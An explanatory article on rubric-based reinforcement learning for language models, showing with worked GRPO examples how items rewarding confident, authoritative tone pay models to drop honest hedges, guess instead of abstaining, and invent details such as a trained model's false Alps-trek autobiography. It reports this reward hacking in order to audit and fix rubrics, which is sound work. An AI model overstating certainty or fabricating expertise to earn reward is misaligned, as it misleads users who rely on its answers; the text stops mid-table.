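# Rubric items that reward confidence, directness and an authoritative tone

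## What tone items are and how their points train a model

In language model training, a rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a second model uses to score a response. Most criteria concern content, such as whether a medical answer names the right drug. Tone items are criteria that reward a response for sounding confident, getting straight to the point, or reading as if an expert wrote it.

Rubrics came into reinforcement learning to score responses that can't be checked automatically. In this stage of training, a model produces responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can do the scoring by comparing the final answer with a known one or running the code against tests, but no such check exists for most questions about a patient's treatment. In *Rubrics as Rewards*,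 Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a separate rubric for each of some 20,000 medical prompts, and trained a small open model on the resulting scores. On HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, their best version did up to 31% better, in relative terms, than a version for which the scoring model simply graded each response from 1 to 10.

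### A small rubric and its judge

Suppose a user asks, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets?" without naming the tablets. An invented rubric for this question might look like this.

| Item | Weight | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| States that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | +5 | content |
| Names paracetamol as a common alternative | +3 | content |
| Tells the user to stop the blood-pressure tablets | −4 | content |
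| Answers in a confident tone | +3 | tone |

Each row is an item, and its weight is the number of points it is worth. A negative weight marks something a good response leaves out. The policy is the model being trained, and the judge is the model that decides which items a response meets.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) includes the instructions given to its judges. The judge reads the prompt, one response and the whole list of items, then gives a short explanation and a verdict of true or false for each item. An item with several parts is true only if every part holds. For a negative item, the judge reports whether the bad property is present, so a concise response gets "false" on the item "Is overly verbose". Judges make mistakes, and cheap ones make more. On medical items, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of three stronger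 models 82.9% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

### From verdicts to a reward

The usual way to turn the verdicts into one number is to add them up, with weights where the rubric has them, as *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) notes. The formula that Mahmoud and colleagues use also gives credit for the negative items that a response avoids:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

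Here $w_k$ is the weight of item $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the item holds and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so rewards are comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics.

Suppose a model answers the ibuprofen question with "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure. Whether an occasional tablet matters for you depends on which drug you take, which you haven't said." The response earns 5 points for stating the main fact and 4 for avoiding the negative item, because it does not tell the user to stop the tablets. It earns none of the 3 points for mentioning paracetamol, and none of the 3 for confidence if the judge reads the second sentence as a lack of confidence. The total weight is 5 + 3 + 4 + 3 = 15, so the reward is 9/15, or 0.60.

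Published systems depart from this formula. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) uses no negative weights, and its weights sum to one. In Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, the judge rates a response on a scale of several tiers for each criterion, instead of answering yes or no. Such scales weaken the link between an item's weight and its effect. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* reports that a judge may separate good from bad responses by a wide margin on one criterion and a narrow one on another, so that equal weights produce unequal gains. The link is weaker still in the best-performing version of Gunjal and colleagues, where the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single overall rating, which doesn't show how much the tone contributed. The yes-or-no sum is common and is the easiest to audit.

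### From the reward to a changed policy

A reward of 0.60 is neither good nor bad in itself. What counts in group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that both Scale AI teams, Gunjal's and Mahmoud's, used, is how a response compares with other responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method as a cheaper substitute for an older one, which needed a second large model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO estimates this from the group itself, in four steps:

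1. The policy produces several responses to one prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a well-known reasoning model, gives 16 per question, and the two rubric studies also used 16.
2. The judge scores each response, and the formula gives each a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread. The outcome is the response's advantage.
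4. The algorithm changes the policy so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. Further terms limit how far one update can move the policy.

In symbols, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of responses. Some versions leave out the division, among them the one in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025). This alters the size of the advantage and leaves its sign alone. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, a special case of the stalled learning that *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) describes for groups of similar responses.

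A group of four is enough to show the procedure at work on the ibuprofen rubric. Response A is the one scored above.

| Response | Points out of 15 | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: main fact, says that the risk depends on the drug | 9 | 0.60 | −0.47 |
| B: main fact, then "You must never combine the two" | 12 | 0.80 | +0.94 |
| C: like A, and names paracetamol | 12 | 0.80 | +0.94 |
| D: "Yes, that is completely fine" | 7 | 0.47 | −1.41 |

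The mean reward is 0.67. A scores below it, so training makes A less likely. B contains the same medical fact as A but adds a flat prohibition that the user's question doesn't support, since an occasional tablet may do no harm for some people and some drugs. No item in the rubric penalises that addition, so B gets the three points for tone, scores above the mean, and becomes more likely. C also becomes more likely, for a better reason. Even D, which confidently gives false reassurance, keeps 7 points, three for its tone and four for not telling the user to stop the tablets.

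In the basic form of GRPO that *DeepSeekMath* describes for rewards on whole responses, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response receives the same advantage, whether or not it helped earn the reward. The same advantage therefore applies to the prohibition in B and to the correct statement about blood pressure. A single update changes the model little, but over thousands of prompts, features that regularly accompany above-average rewards become more common. If most of the rubrics contain a tone item, a confident tone is likely to be one of those features.

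### Hedges, calibration and abstention

To say what a tone item may remove from a response, one needs a few terms for the expression of doubt.

A *hedge* is wording that lowers the stated certainty of a claim, as in "An occasional ibuprofen is probably safe with amlodipine, but I am less sure about lisinopril without knowing how well your kidneys work." This hedge is useful because the reader learns which claim is doubtful and what information would settle it.

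An *empty hedge* is a caveat that leaves out what is uncertain, how uncertain it is and why. For example, a writer could add "Everyone is different, so results may vary" to any medical answer, and the reader would learn nothing about that answer from it.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and how often the claims are right. Take the sentence "I am about 80% sure that these tablets contain a diuretic." A policy is well calibrated at this level if, of all the claims that it makes with 80% confidence, about four in five are true. More generally, for every level of confidence $p$,

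$$P(\text{claim is true} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p.$$

Calibration is therefore a property of many claims together. Whether the sentence about the diuretic is true or false, that alone doesn't show that 80% was the wrong figure.

*Abstention* is when a model declines to answer because it lacks the answer, as in "I don't recognise that brand name, so I can't tell you whether ibuprofen is safe with it." It differs from a refusal on safety or policy grounds, where the model may well have the answer.

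A response can contain so many empty hedges that the reader misses a plain fact. People who add "avoids unnecessary hedging" to a rubric are usually thinking of such responses. But a grader applying the same item can also penalize the useful sentence about lisinopril or the abstention on the brand name.

### Three families of tone items

*Decisiveness* items reward commitment to one answer. A typical item is "Gives a single clear answer." Published rubrics contain similar items, though often with content attached. One medical rubric in Gunjal and colleagues concerns a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. It gives five points, the highest weight on its scale, to a response that "must state a clear recommendation" of about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. The judge can check the dose against the reference answer. Without the dose, this would be a pure tone item,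 which a clear recommendation of any dose would satisfy. The instructions to the model that wrote these rubrics also suggested, for multiple-choice questions, an essential item for "a clear statement" of the final answer. This is harmless enough in an exam with one right option, where the item does little more than make the answer easy to find, but it may not be harmless in a consultation where the right response is a range or a question back to the patient.

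*Hedging penalties* lower a response's score for expressing doubt. They come as positive items ("avoids unnecessary hedging") or as negative ones ("hedges excessively", with a weight of, say, −3), and the reward formula treats the two forms alike. Moonshot AI's published rubric for its Kimi K2 model has rules of this kind. A response can satisfy a decisiveness item and still lose points for hedging. For example, "Take paracetamol, though I am not certain that it suits you" would meet a decisiveness item because it gives one clear answer, but it might lose points under a hedging penalty because it also expresses doubt.

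*Expertise* items reward a response that "sounds like a specialist" or "writes with authority". It is less clear what these items reward, because specialists differ from lay people in many ways at once. They use technical terms, quote exact figures, cite studies and mention cases they have treated. A policy can imitate all of these without a human expert's training and experience.

Rewarding a model's manner can also change the content of its answers, as in an example from Huang and colleagues, although their rubric was for a plain narrative style and not for expertise. It told the judge to value authenticity of voice above "literary polish or technical correctness", and one of its criteria was wisdom that emerges "from lived experience". Asked when in its life it had felt most alive, the model before training replied that it does not have personal moments as humans do. The trained model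 described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, where the snow gave way under its boots on the third day. One pair of outputs proves little, and the question invites a story, but the trained model gave a false autobiography even though the criteria quoted here concern voice and style.

### What the judge cannot observe

All of these items share a difficulty that better wording alone does not remove. The judge usually has only the prompt, the rubric and the text of one response, so it can recognise the tone but not whether the policy knows the answer. Here, a policy "knows" an answer if it gets the question right reliably, over repeated attempts and changes of wording, which need not imply anything about an inner life. Two policies might both write "Your tablets contain a diuretic," when one is right on questions of this type 95 times in 100 and the other 55 times. A confidence item gives both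 the same points for the identical sentence, although only the first policy is reliable enough to justify leaving out a hedge.

A strong judge, or one with a reference answer, can mark a false claim as false, and the response then loses content points. But if tone is a separate item, the confident error still keeps its tone points, and when a claim is true, the judge cannot distinguish a lucky guess from a well-founded claim. A judge with medical knowledge can also check doubts about the subject, as when trials of a drug disagree. It cannot check doubts that come from the policy's own limits, such as an unreliable memory for a rare brand name, because no textbook records them. The word "unnecessary" in "avoids unnecessary hedging" is therefore a weak safeguard. Whether a hedge is necessary depends partly on how reliable the policy is on that very question, and the judge lacks this information,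 so it will probably go by how the sentence sounds.

Adding a negative item, "Is overconfident", might not restore the balance, because the judge would need the same missing information to apply it. Mahmoud and colleagues note that a rubric can list the facts an answer should contain, but that the ways an answer can become misleading, overconfident or subtly false are much harder to list. They classified 12,956 items from the rubrics of 500 prompts and found 90.2% of the weight on items that reward the presence of something and only 8.6% on items that require the judge to verify correctness or that require something to be absent. An overconfidence item would add to the smaller share. Some of the information the judge lacks does exist during training. If the 16 responses to one prompt contradict each other on a point of fact, the policy evidently cannot answer reliably, but a judge that reads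 each response separately cannot detect the contradiction.

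## Finding tone items in a rubric and deciding which to keep

Because the judge cannot check how reliable the policy is, anyone who approves a rubric needs to know which of its points depend on how a response sounds. Searching the rubric items for the word "confident" will miss many of them, because tone items often have names such as "clarity" or "professionalism", and some of the wording that affects scores is in the instructions to the judge.

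### The rewording test

To find tone items, an auditor can rewrite a response in a different manner while keeping the facts the same, then compare how each item applies to the two versions. The auditor marks any item on which a judge could reasonably pass one version and fail the other.

A user asks, "Should I fix my mortgage rate for two years or for five?" without saying whether she may move house. One answer might read, "I lean towards five years, though I could be wrong about where rates are heading. A five-year deal protects you if they rise. If you may move before it ends, check the charge for leaving early." A reworded version might read, "Fix for five years. This protects you if rates rise. If you may move before the deal ends, check the charge for leaving early." Both versions recommend the same term and contain the same facts about mortgages, but the writer sounds surer in the second.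 The rubric item "Mentions the charge for leaving early" is true of both, so the auditor leaves it unmarked. "Answers decisively" may well be true of the reworded version only, so the auditor marks it.

Both versions keep the condition about moving house because it is a fact about mortgages that the user can act on. The words "I could be wrong" also give information, but about the writer, and the judge can't check it. The test therefore varies the stated confidence and keeps the conditions the same.

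In practice the audit has five steps:

1. Collect everything that the judge reads: the items, any descriptions of score levels, the general instructions, worked examples of grading, and reference answers.
2. Split every item that has several parts into single requirements.
3. Apply the rewording test to each requirement, and mark it if the verdict could change.
4. Sort the marked requirements into decisiveness items, hedging penalties and expertise items. Put matters of layout, such as paragraph length, on a separate list.
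5. For every entry on either list, write down the cheapest change by which a policy could earn the points, and ask what a reader would lose by it.

The fifth step is as necessary for layout items as it is for tone items. The easiest way to meet a 120-word limit may be to cut the sentence about moving house, even though the limit has nothing to do with confidence.

The test misses items that a policy could satisfy by making up details. For example, it doesn't mark "Cites two studies", because rewording a response can't supply the citations. Requirements for specific detail therefore need a separate check. The test also marks items that reward stated doubt, as some HealthBench criteria do, because an empty hedge might satisfy them.

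### Ten items, sorted

The table applies the test to ten items that a rubric for the mortgage question might contain. Eight are invented. The single-answer rule comes from *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report on its model of that name. The item on professional expression paraphrases a task in CNFinBench, a finance benchmark for language models described in *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2026).

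| Item | Origin | Can rewording change the verdict? | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the charge for leaving a deal early | invented | no | content |
| Recommends a term and gives a reason that fits the user's plans | invented | in part | content, with some decisiveness |
| Offers a single, well-defined answer where the user expects a choice | *Kimi K2* | yes | decisiveness |
| Puts the recommendation in the first sentence | invented | yes, by reordering | layout |
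| Avoids unnecessary hedging | invented | yes | hedging penalty |
| Contains no disclaimers about its own reliability | invented | yes | hedging penalty |
| Sounds like an experienced mortgage adviser | invented | yes | expertise |
| Keeps a stable professional expression when its role changes | Ding and colleagues | yes | expertise |
| Explains clearly and confidently how the early-exit charge works | invented | in part | content, with hidden tone |
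| Stays under 120 words | invented | yes | layout |

The item on recommending a term shows why the auditor splits requirements first. The recommendation and the reason that fits the user's plans are both content. Rewording can't fix a response that lists advantages and disadvantages without choosing. But a strict judge might not accept "I lean towards five years" as a recommendation, and the verdict would then depend on how firmly the response is worded. Any requirement that the recommendation be firm belongs with the decisiveness items.

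An item that requires the recommendation to come first rewards placement, though it looks like an item that rewards decisiveness. "I lean towards five years, though I could be wrong" passes if it comes at the start, so a policy can earn these points by moving the sentence without removing the doubt.

"Avoids unnecessary hedging" lets a judge accept a hedge as necessary, though the judge is poorly equipped to decide. "Contains no disclaimers about its own reliability" is the stricter of the two hedging penalties because it allows no exceptions. A policy fails it every time it abstains because it doesn't recognise the name of a mortgage product, or correctly warns that its figures may be out of date.

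### Tone inside content items and instructions

A single adverb can turn a content item into a tone item. For example, a rubric might give five points for "Explains clearly and confidently how the early-exit charge works". Under the judge instructions published by Mahmoud and colleagues, an item with several parts is true only if every part holds, so a response that explains the charge correctly but adds "I think" could lose all five points. A spreadsheet of weights would list the item as five points for content and none for tone.

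The single-answer rule in *Kimi K2* is also easy to miss, because it is the last sentence of a rule called "Clarity and Relevance" that otherwise covers brevity, relevance and compact formatting. An auditor who sorted Moonshot's rules by name would probably file this one under layout. The word "clearly" is ambiguous too, since it can mean that a reader will understand the answer or that the answer commits to one option. "It depends on whether you move: five years if you stay, two if you may sell" is easy to understand but doesn't commit to one option.

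General instructions to the judge are easier to overlook because they have no row or weight in the rubric. An instruction such as "Favour answers that a senior adviser would be happy to sign" can affect the verdict on every item. The auditor should apply the rewording test to each sentence of these instructions too.

Tone rules can also reach the judge through the prompt. *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) includes a default style for an agent that writes research reports. The style calls for careful, verifiable text that stays faithful to the evidence. It also bans "execution disclaimers", notes from the author and descriptions of the target audience, so that the report is polished and self-contained. The ban may well be meant to remove clutter, such as a remark on how many searches the agent ran. But an agent could also apply it to "Two of the five databases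 were unavailable", which readers need to know to weigh the findings. The style is an instruction to the writing agent, not a rubric. But if a team trained on such prompts with an item like "Follows all style instructions", the ban would penalize hedging, and the auditor would not find it in the list of items.

### "Professional expression" in a financial benchmark

CNFinBench has 29 tasks. Ding and colleagues used it to compare 22 models, with language models as judges and task-specific rubrics. In the Role_Adapt task, a model switches between roles such as customer service and has to adapt its tone and duties to each one while maintaining "stable professional expression".

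"Professional" can describe how someone speaks or how they meet their duties. A customer-service agent who declines to recommend a fund because only a licensed adviser may do so is acting professionally, even if the reply is halting. Another agent who recommends a fund in fluent, correct jargon may sound more professional while breaking the rules of the role. If a judge gives a single score for professionalism, readers can't tell which quality the judge rewarded.

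An auditor can separate tone items from content items by checking whether a change of wording alone could satisfy them. "Stays within the duties of the current role" is a content item, because rewording forbidden advice doesn't make it permitted. "Is polite" depends on wording but doesn't discourage honest doubt. "Sounds professional" rewards sounding like an expert, which a policy can do through vocabulary alone.

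A good test response for any professionalism item is a correction, such as "The interest figure I gave earlier was wrong; the correct one is 4.2%." CNFinBench itself includes a task, Self_Reflect, in which a model has to examine its own output and correct any factual or logical errors. Ding and colleagues place it in the same group as Role_Adapt. Human professionals correct themselves, so a sound professionalism item should let the correction pass. A judge that scores responses on smoothness might count it as a lapse, and a policy trained on that judge's scores would learn not to correct its errors.

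CNFinBench evaluates models rather than training them, so a poor item in it would distort a ranking without directly changing any model. The item can still affect training if a team copies it into a reward or uses benchmark scores to choose which version of a model to keep.

### The Kimi K2 rubric

Moonshot's model is the best-documented case of tone rules in the training of a large model, because the company published its general rules together with a warning about them. According to *Kimi K2*, Moonshot let the model judge its own work on creative writing and open-ended questions:

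1. K2, in the role of policy, writes several responses to a prompt.
2. K2, in the role of critic, compares the responses in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranks them.
3. The training algorithm then updates the policy, much as GRPO does.

The critic works from three sets of rules. The core rubrics express the general values Moonshot wants in an assistant. The prescriptive rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking. Moonshot's data team writes the third set by hand for particular kinds of instruction. Some rules can be mandatory, but the critic can otherwise weigh the rubrics against its "internal priors", the preferences it has from earlier training.

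This arrangement is harder to audit than a list with weights. The published rules have no point values, so nobody outside Moonshot can calculate how much the single-answer rule counts. The critic's own preferences also affect its judgments. It first learned to judge from a mixture of public and in-house preference data, and if the people or models that produced those data favored confident answers, the critic may favor them too, even without a written rule.

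Moonshot took two precautions that might limit the damage. It kept updating the critic during training with results from tasks that have checkable answers, to ground the critic's more subjective judgements. It also trained a separate judge to detect factual claims made without evidence in the context. Neither precaution addresses doubt directly. Training a critic to recognise wrong proofs does not teach it when "I might be wrong" is warranted, and the judge checks for evidence in the context, which an answer from memory usually lacks.

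#### The published rules

The appendix to *Kimi K2* contains three core rules. "Clarity and Relevance" includes the single-answer rule. "Conversational Fluency and Engagement" covers natural dialogue, sparing use of follow-up questions, and a tone that suits the context. "Objective and Grounded Interaction" discourages flattery and what Moonshot calls metacommentary, meaning remarks on the query or the conversation instead of the task.

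An auditor would mark the single-answer rule at once and should also check the rules on follow-up questions and metacommentary. A critic that is strict about follow-up questions may rank a response lower for asking "Do you expect to move within five years?", although the mortgage answer depends on the reply. A critic might also treat "You haven't said which tablets you take" as metacommentary, because it is a remark on the query. Moonshot's wording requires neither reading, and the word "judiciously", which it applies to the use of follow-up questions, is evidence against the first. The fifth step of the audit should reveal misreadings like these.

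The two prescriptive rules forbid a response from opening with a compliment to the user or the question, and from explaining why it is good or how well it has met the request. These rules would prevent reward hacking. A sentence like "This answer covers every aspect of your question" gives the user almost no information, but it may sway a critic, and a policy rewarded for such sentences would write more of them.

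#### Moonshot's warning

In a short section on limitations after the rules, Moonshot writes that the framework may favour responses that appear confident and assertive, even where the matter is ambiguous or subjective. It gives two reasons. First, the prescriptive rules prohibit self-assessments, explicit disclaimers and hedging language such as "I might be wrong". Moonshot grants that such phrases can express humility, but says they are often penalised as uninformative or performative. Second, the preference for direct, decisive answers may discourage caution or the presentation of several viewpoints. As a result, the model may "occasionally overstate certainty". Moonshot says future versions may treat calibrated uncertainty in finer detail.

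The warning does not match the published rules. Neither prescriptive rule mentions hedging or disclaimers. One is about compliments, and the other is about sentences that praise the response, which is the opposite of saying "I might be wrong". The critic may have used a longer version of the rules than the one in print. Or it may have applied the ban on self-praise to every self-assessment, and Moonshot described what it saw the critic do. The warning may also just be a careless summary. The published text doesn't show which explanation is right, and this matters to anyone who wants to borrow the rules, since the printed ones might not produce the behaviour that Moonshot describes.

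The single-answer rule also has a broader scope in the warning. The rule itself applies when the user expects a choice, but in the warning, decisive answers earn rewards when users ask for "a recommendation or explanation". Requests for explanations are a far larger group, and many good explanations have to report that experts disagree.

Moonshot calls the preference for confidence a potential side effect, but the appendix doesn't measure it. The appendix doesn't compare K2 with and without the rules, or report how often K2 was right when it sounded certain. The main report does include factual accuracy results. K2 correctly answered 31.0% of the questions in SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, and on one test of answers from supplied documents, 7.4% of its output contained unsupported material. An accuracy figure doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions or show how confident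 the wrong answers sounded. But when a model gets fewer than a third of a set of questions right, its users have much to gain from it saying "I might be wrong" when an answer is doubtful.

#### Later Kimi models

For the next version, Moonshot extended rubric-based judging from conversation to coding agents, search agents and agents that produce documents or web pages, according to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). To reduce reward hacking, it also replaced a single set of preferences with several alternative rubrics for different task contexts. This could help with tone, because a rule written for one task, such as advice on choosing a mortgage, need not apply to another, such as search. The report names some of the values that the judges apply: helpfulness, response readiness, relevance, a suitable level of detail, attractive design and strict instruction following. These examples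 do not include honest expression of doubt, and Moonshot does not give the wording of the rubrics alongside them.

For its evaluations with search tools, Moonshot instructed K2.5 to confirm uncertain information by searching. That is a good way to handle doubts that a search can resolve, but it doesn't cover what the model should write when the search fails.

There is even less evidence about the next model, K3. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) mentions reinforcement learning across general, agentic and coding tasks, but not rubrics or calibration. In the model's announcement, Kimi (2026) admits that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when the user's intent is ambiguous. This is somewhat like giving a single answer where the model should give two, but Kimi attributes the behaviour to an emphasis on long and difficult tasks, so it is not evidence about the old tone rules.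 It remains unclear whether Moonshot ever made the refinement it had suggested.

### What readers gain from a direct answer

Moonshot's rules address a real complaint. Empty hedges can bury the answer, and they protect the writer but leave the reader worse off. If every claim comes with "this may vary", no claim can be plainly wrong, so a rubric that penalised errors but not empty hedges could train a policy to rely on them.

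Users also ask for recommendations because they have to act. A borrower choosing between two loan terms must sign for one of them, and a balanced list of considerations leaves her with the work she wanted help with. This is a strong reason for a response to choose an option, but not for it to sound certain. "Take the five-year deal. I'd put the chance that it turns out cheaper at about 60%" gives her a clear answer with an honest probability. Advice can be firm even when the facts are very uncertain. Someone with sudden chest pain should call an ambulance, although nobody yet knows the cause. Decisiveness items go wrong when the judge treats doubt about the facts as a failure to choose.

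In July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall on the LMSYS Arena, where users compare anonymous answers. *Kimi K2* reports that the rank was based on over 3,000 votes. The ranking is consistent with people liking direct answers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the rubric, because users vote on the whole response, including whether it is right.

#### Studies of uncertain advice

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice about an uncertain event, made a forecast, and then rated the advice or, in some studies, chose between two advisers. They judged confident advisers more favorably than those who said they were "not sure", but they did not judge advisers less favorably for giving a range of outcomes, a numerical probability, or a statement that one outcome was more likely than another. When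 they had to choose, they tended to prefer an adviser whose advice was uncertain to one whose advice was certain.

The participants objected to an adviser who seemed unsure of himself, not to uncertainty in the forecast. A response can therefore sound assured, which readers like, and still include the probability they need. However, the advisers in these studies were human, and ratings of advice don't show whether people relied on it wisely.

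*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment on reliance, in which 404 participants answered medical questions with or without answers from a fictional search engine based on a language model. Some of those answers contained expressions of uncertainty. When the system wrote in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often, and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects in the same direction, which were not statistically significant.

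Phrases like "I'm not sure" made human advisers less popular but helped people avoid a machine's mistakes. "I'm not sure" also closely resembles "I might be wrong", which Moonshot says its rules prohibit. A rubric author who wants high ratings and one who wants users to reach correct conclusions could therefore make opposite decisions about the same item. Ranges and probabilities might serve both aims, but neither experiment shows this for language models, because Gaertig and Simmons did not study reliance on a machine, and Kim and colleagues studied verbal expressions of uncertainty rather than numerical ones.

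Expertise items have a similar drawback. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people judged accuracy better. Thorough, expert-sounding prose can raise trust by itself, so an item that rewards it needs a better justification than that users respond well to it.

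### Deciding item by item

After sorting the marked items, the auditor can check whether a response that states its real doubts, specifically and briefly, can still earn full points on each one. To do this, the auditor can write the answer a careful specialist would give if she were only as reliable as the policy on this type of question, then score it against each item. In the mortgage case, the answer might be, "Take the five-year deal unless you may move. I can't predict rates, so treat this as protection against a rise and not as a bet on one."

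The items that this answer passes are worth keeping. They include "Puts the recommendation in the first sentence" and a ban on opening compliments. They also include "Recommends a term", as long as the judge's instructions allow a conditional recommendation. These items give users most of what they want from directness, and a policy can satisfy them without claiming knowledge it lacks.

A rubric writer should narrow an item that has a sound purpose but might cause a careful answer to fail. The single-answer rule is useful when the options exclude each other and the user has supplied the facts needed to choose between them. Otherwise, it should allow an answer for each case or a question back to the user. "Avoids unnecessary hedging" should apply only to empty hedges, because a judge can recognise these from the text alone. "Explains clearly and confidently" should become "Explains clearly".

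An item should be removed if all of its content can be moved into other items. Once "stays within the duties of the role" and "uses the correct terms" are separate items, "sounds like an experienced adviser" rewards only tone. "Contains no disclaimers about its own reliability" should also be removed, because it penalises the policy most where honest doubt is most useful.

Whether to keep a tone item can depend on the prompts it is used with. If a company's assistant reads opening hours from a database and a program checks them, "States the opening hours without hedging" is a reasonable item, because the check ensures that the confidence is deserved. A similar item in a rubric for medical questions answered from memory would have no such check. An auditor should therefore approve an item for a particular set of prompts, and review it again when someone reuses the rubric on a different set.

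A reviewer can decide whether to keep a tone item without knowing why it was written. Someone tired of evasive answers may have written "Answers with authority" without further thought, or someone may have wanted users to trust the model more than they should, because trusting users come back. In either case, the judge gets the same words and the policy receives the same reward. Moonshot wrote its prescriptive rules to stop the policy from earning a higher rank through flattery, but still expected them to favour overstated certainty. An auditor looking for bad intent would have passed those rules, and accusing Moonshot of it would have been unfair. It is better to record the item's wording, the easiest way to satisfy it, and what the reader would lose, then ask whoever wrote it for a version that a careful answer can pass.

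## Calculating what a tone item pays for

How strongly a rubric item affects a policy depends on the item's weight, how often the policy is right, what the rubric deducts for a wrong answer, and how the training algorithm turns points into advantages. An auditor can work through most of this on paper before training starts.

### Firm, hedged and abstaining answers

Suppose a user asks whether a particular brand of blood-pressure tablet contains a diuretic. The policy can answer firmly ("Yes, it contains a diuretic"), hedge the same answer ("I think it does, but I'm not sure about this brand"), or abstain ("I don't recognise that brand").

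Let $p$ be the chance that the policy's answer is right. The rubric gives $a$ points for a right answer, deducts $c$ for a wrong one, and gives $d$ for a decisive tone. Assume for now that the judge marks correctness accurately whatever the tone, that only the firm answer earns the tone points, and that an abstention earns and loses nothing. The expected points are then

$$\text{firm: } pa-(1-p)c+d \qquad \text{hedged: } pa-(1-p)c \qquad \text{abstaining: } 0$$

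With $a=5$, $c=5$ and $d=2$, this gives:

| Chance of being right | Firm | Hedged | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | −1.0 | −3.0 | 0 |

The firm answer scores 2 points more than the hedged one in every row, because every term containing $p$ cancels and only $d$ is left. The policy therefore can't learn from the tone item when to be sure. Without that item, the two answers would tie at every $p$, so correctness points alone don't teach a policy to hedge well or push it towards firmness.

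At 0.40, the tone item also changes the policy's best reply from abstaining to making a firm guess. With the item, such a guess earns a point on average, although it is wrong six times in ten.

The reward formula given earlier, from Mahmoud and colleagues, credits a response for avoiding negative items and divides by the total weight. Here, that adds 5 points to every reply and divides the result by 12, so the ranking stays the same. Another common formula, which keeps the reward from falling below zero, can change the ranking. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training on medical questions, uses this formula. If the rubric had only these three items, a firm wrong answer would total −3 points, which the formula would raise to 0, the same as for an abstention. Those 3 points would count against the answer only if it had earned points on other items.

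### The guessing threshold

A firm guess beats an abstention when $pa-(1-p)c+d>0$, which rearranges to

$$p>\frac{c-d}{a+c}.$$

With $a=5$ and $c=5$, the threshold is 0.5 without a tone item and 0.3 with one worth 2 points. With the same tone item and $c=0$, the threshold is negative, so guessing raises the score even if the policy is certain to be wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling the model such a threshold, for example 0.5 with a penalty of one point. A hidden bonus for tone would make the real threshold lower than the stated one.

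In practice, rubrics often have no penalty for false claims. All the weights in the datasets that Mahmoud and colleagues used were positive, so an answer could not lose points for a false claim. Completeness items lower the threshold further, because a full answer can earn their points whether or not it is right. If completeness is worth 3 points and decisiveness 2, together they cancel a 5-point penalty and the threshold falls to zero.

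A rubric author could restore the threshold of 0.5 by raising the penalty from 5 to 9, since $(9-2)/(5+9)=0.5$. This would give the policy an incentive to abstain more often. But the firm answer would still score 2 points more than the hedged one, so the policy would have no incentive to hedge when it did answer.

The threshold falls by $d/(a+c)$, which is also the improvement in accuracy that would earn as many points as dropping a hedge. Here it is 2/10, so deleting "I think" earns as many points as going from 55% to 75% right. With no penalty for errors, the equivalent improvement is 40 percentage points. The policy can delete a hedge immediately, but it has to acquire knowledge to become more accurate.

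*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes the same argument about any item that is easy to meet. Under a weighted sum, each item adds a fixed number of points however hard it is to meet, so a reminder to drink water can add as much as a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care. The researchers checked this before training by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. They didn't test removing hedges, so the results support the argument but don't show how much tone affects the reward. They also note that the argument concerns what the reward favours and doesn't prove what training will produce.

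### A group that differs only in tone

GRPO complicates the calculation because it compares responses within a group. For example, a rubric might give 5 points for correctness, 3 for completeness and 2 for decisiveness, with no penalties. The policy writes four responses to one prompt. All four are complete but wrong, and two are firm while two contain a hedge.

| Responses | Correctness | Completeness | Decisiveness | Reward | Advantage |
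|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firm | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0.50 | +1 |
| Two hedged | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.30 | −1 |

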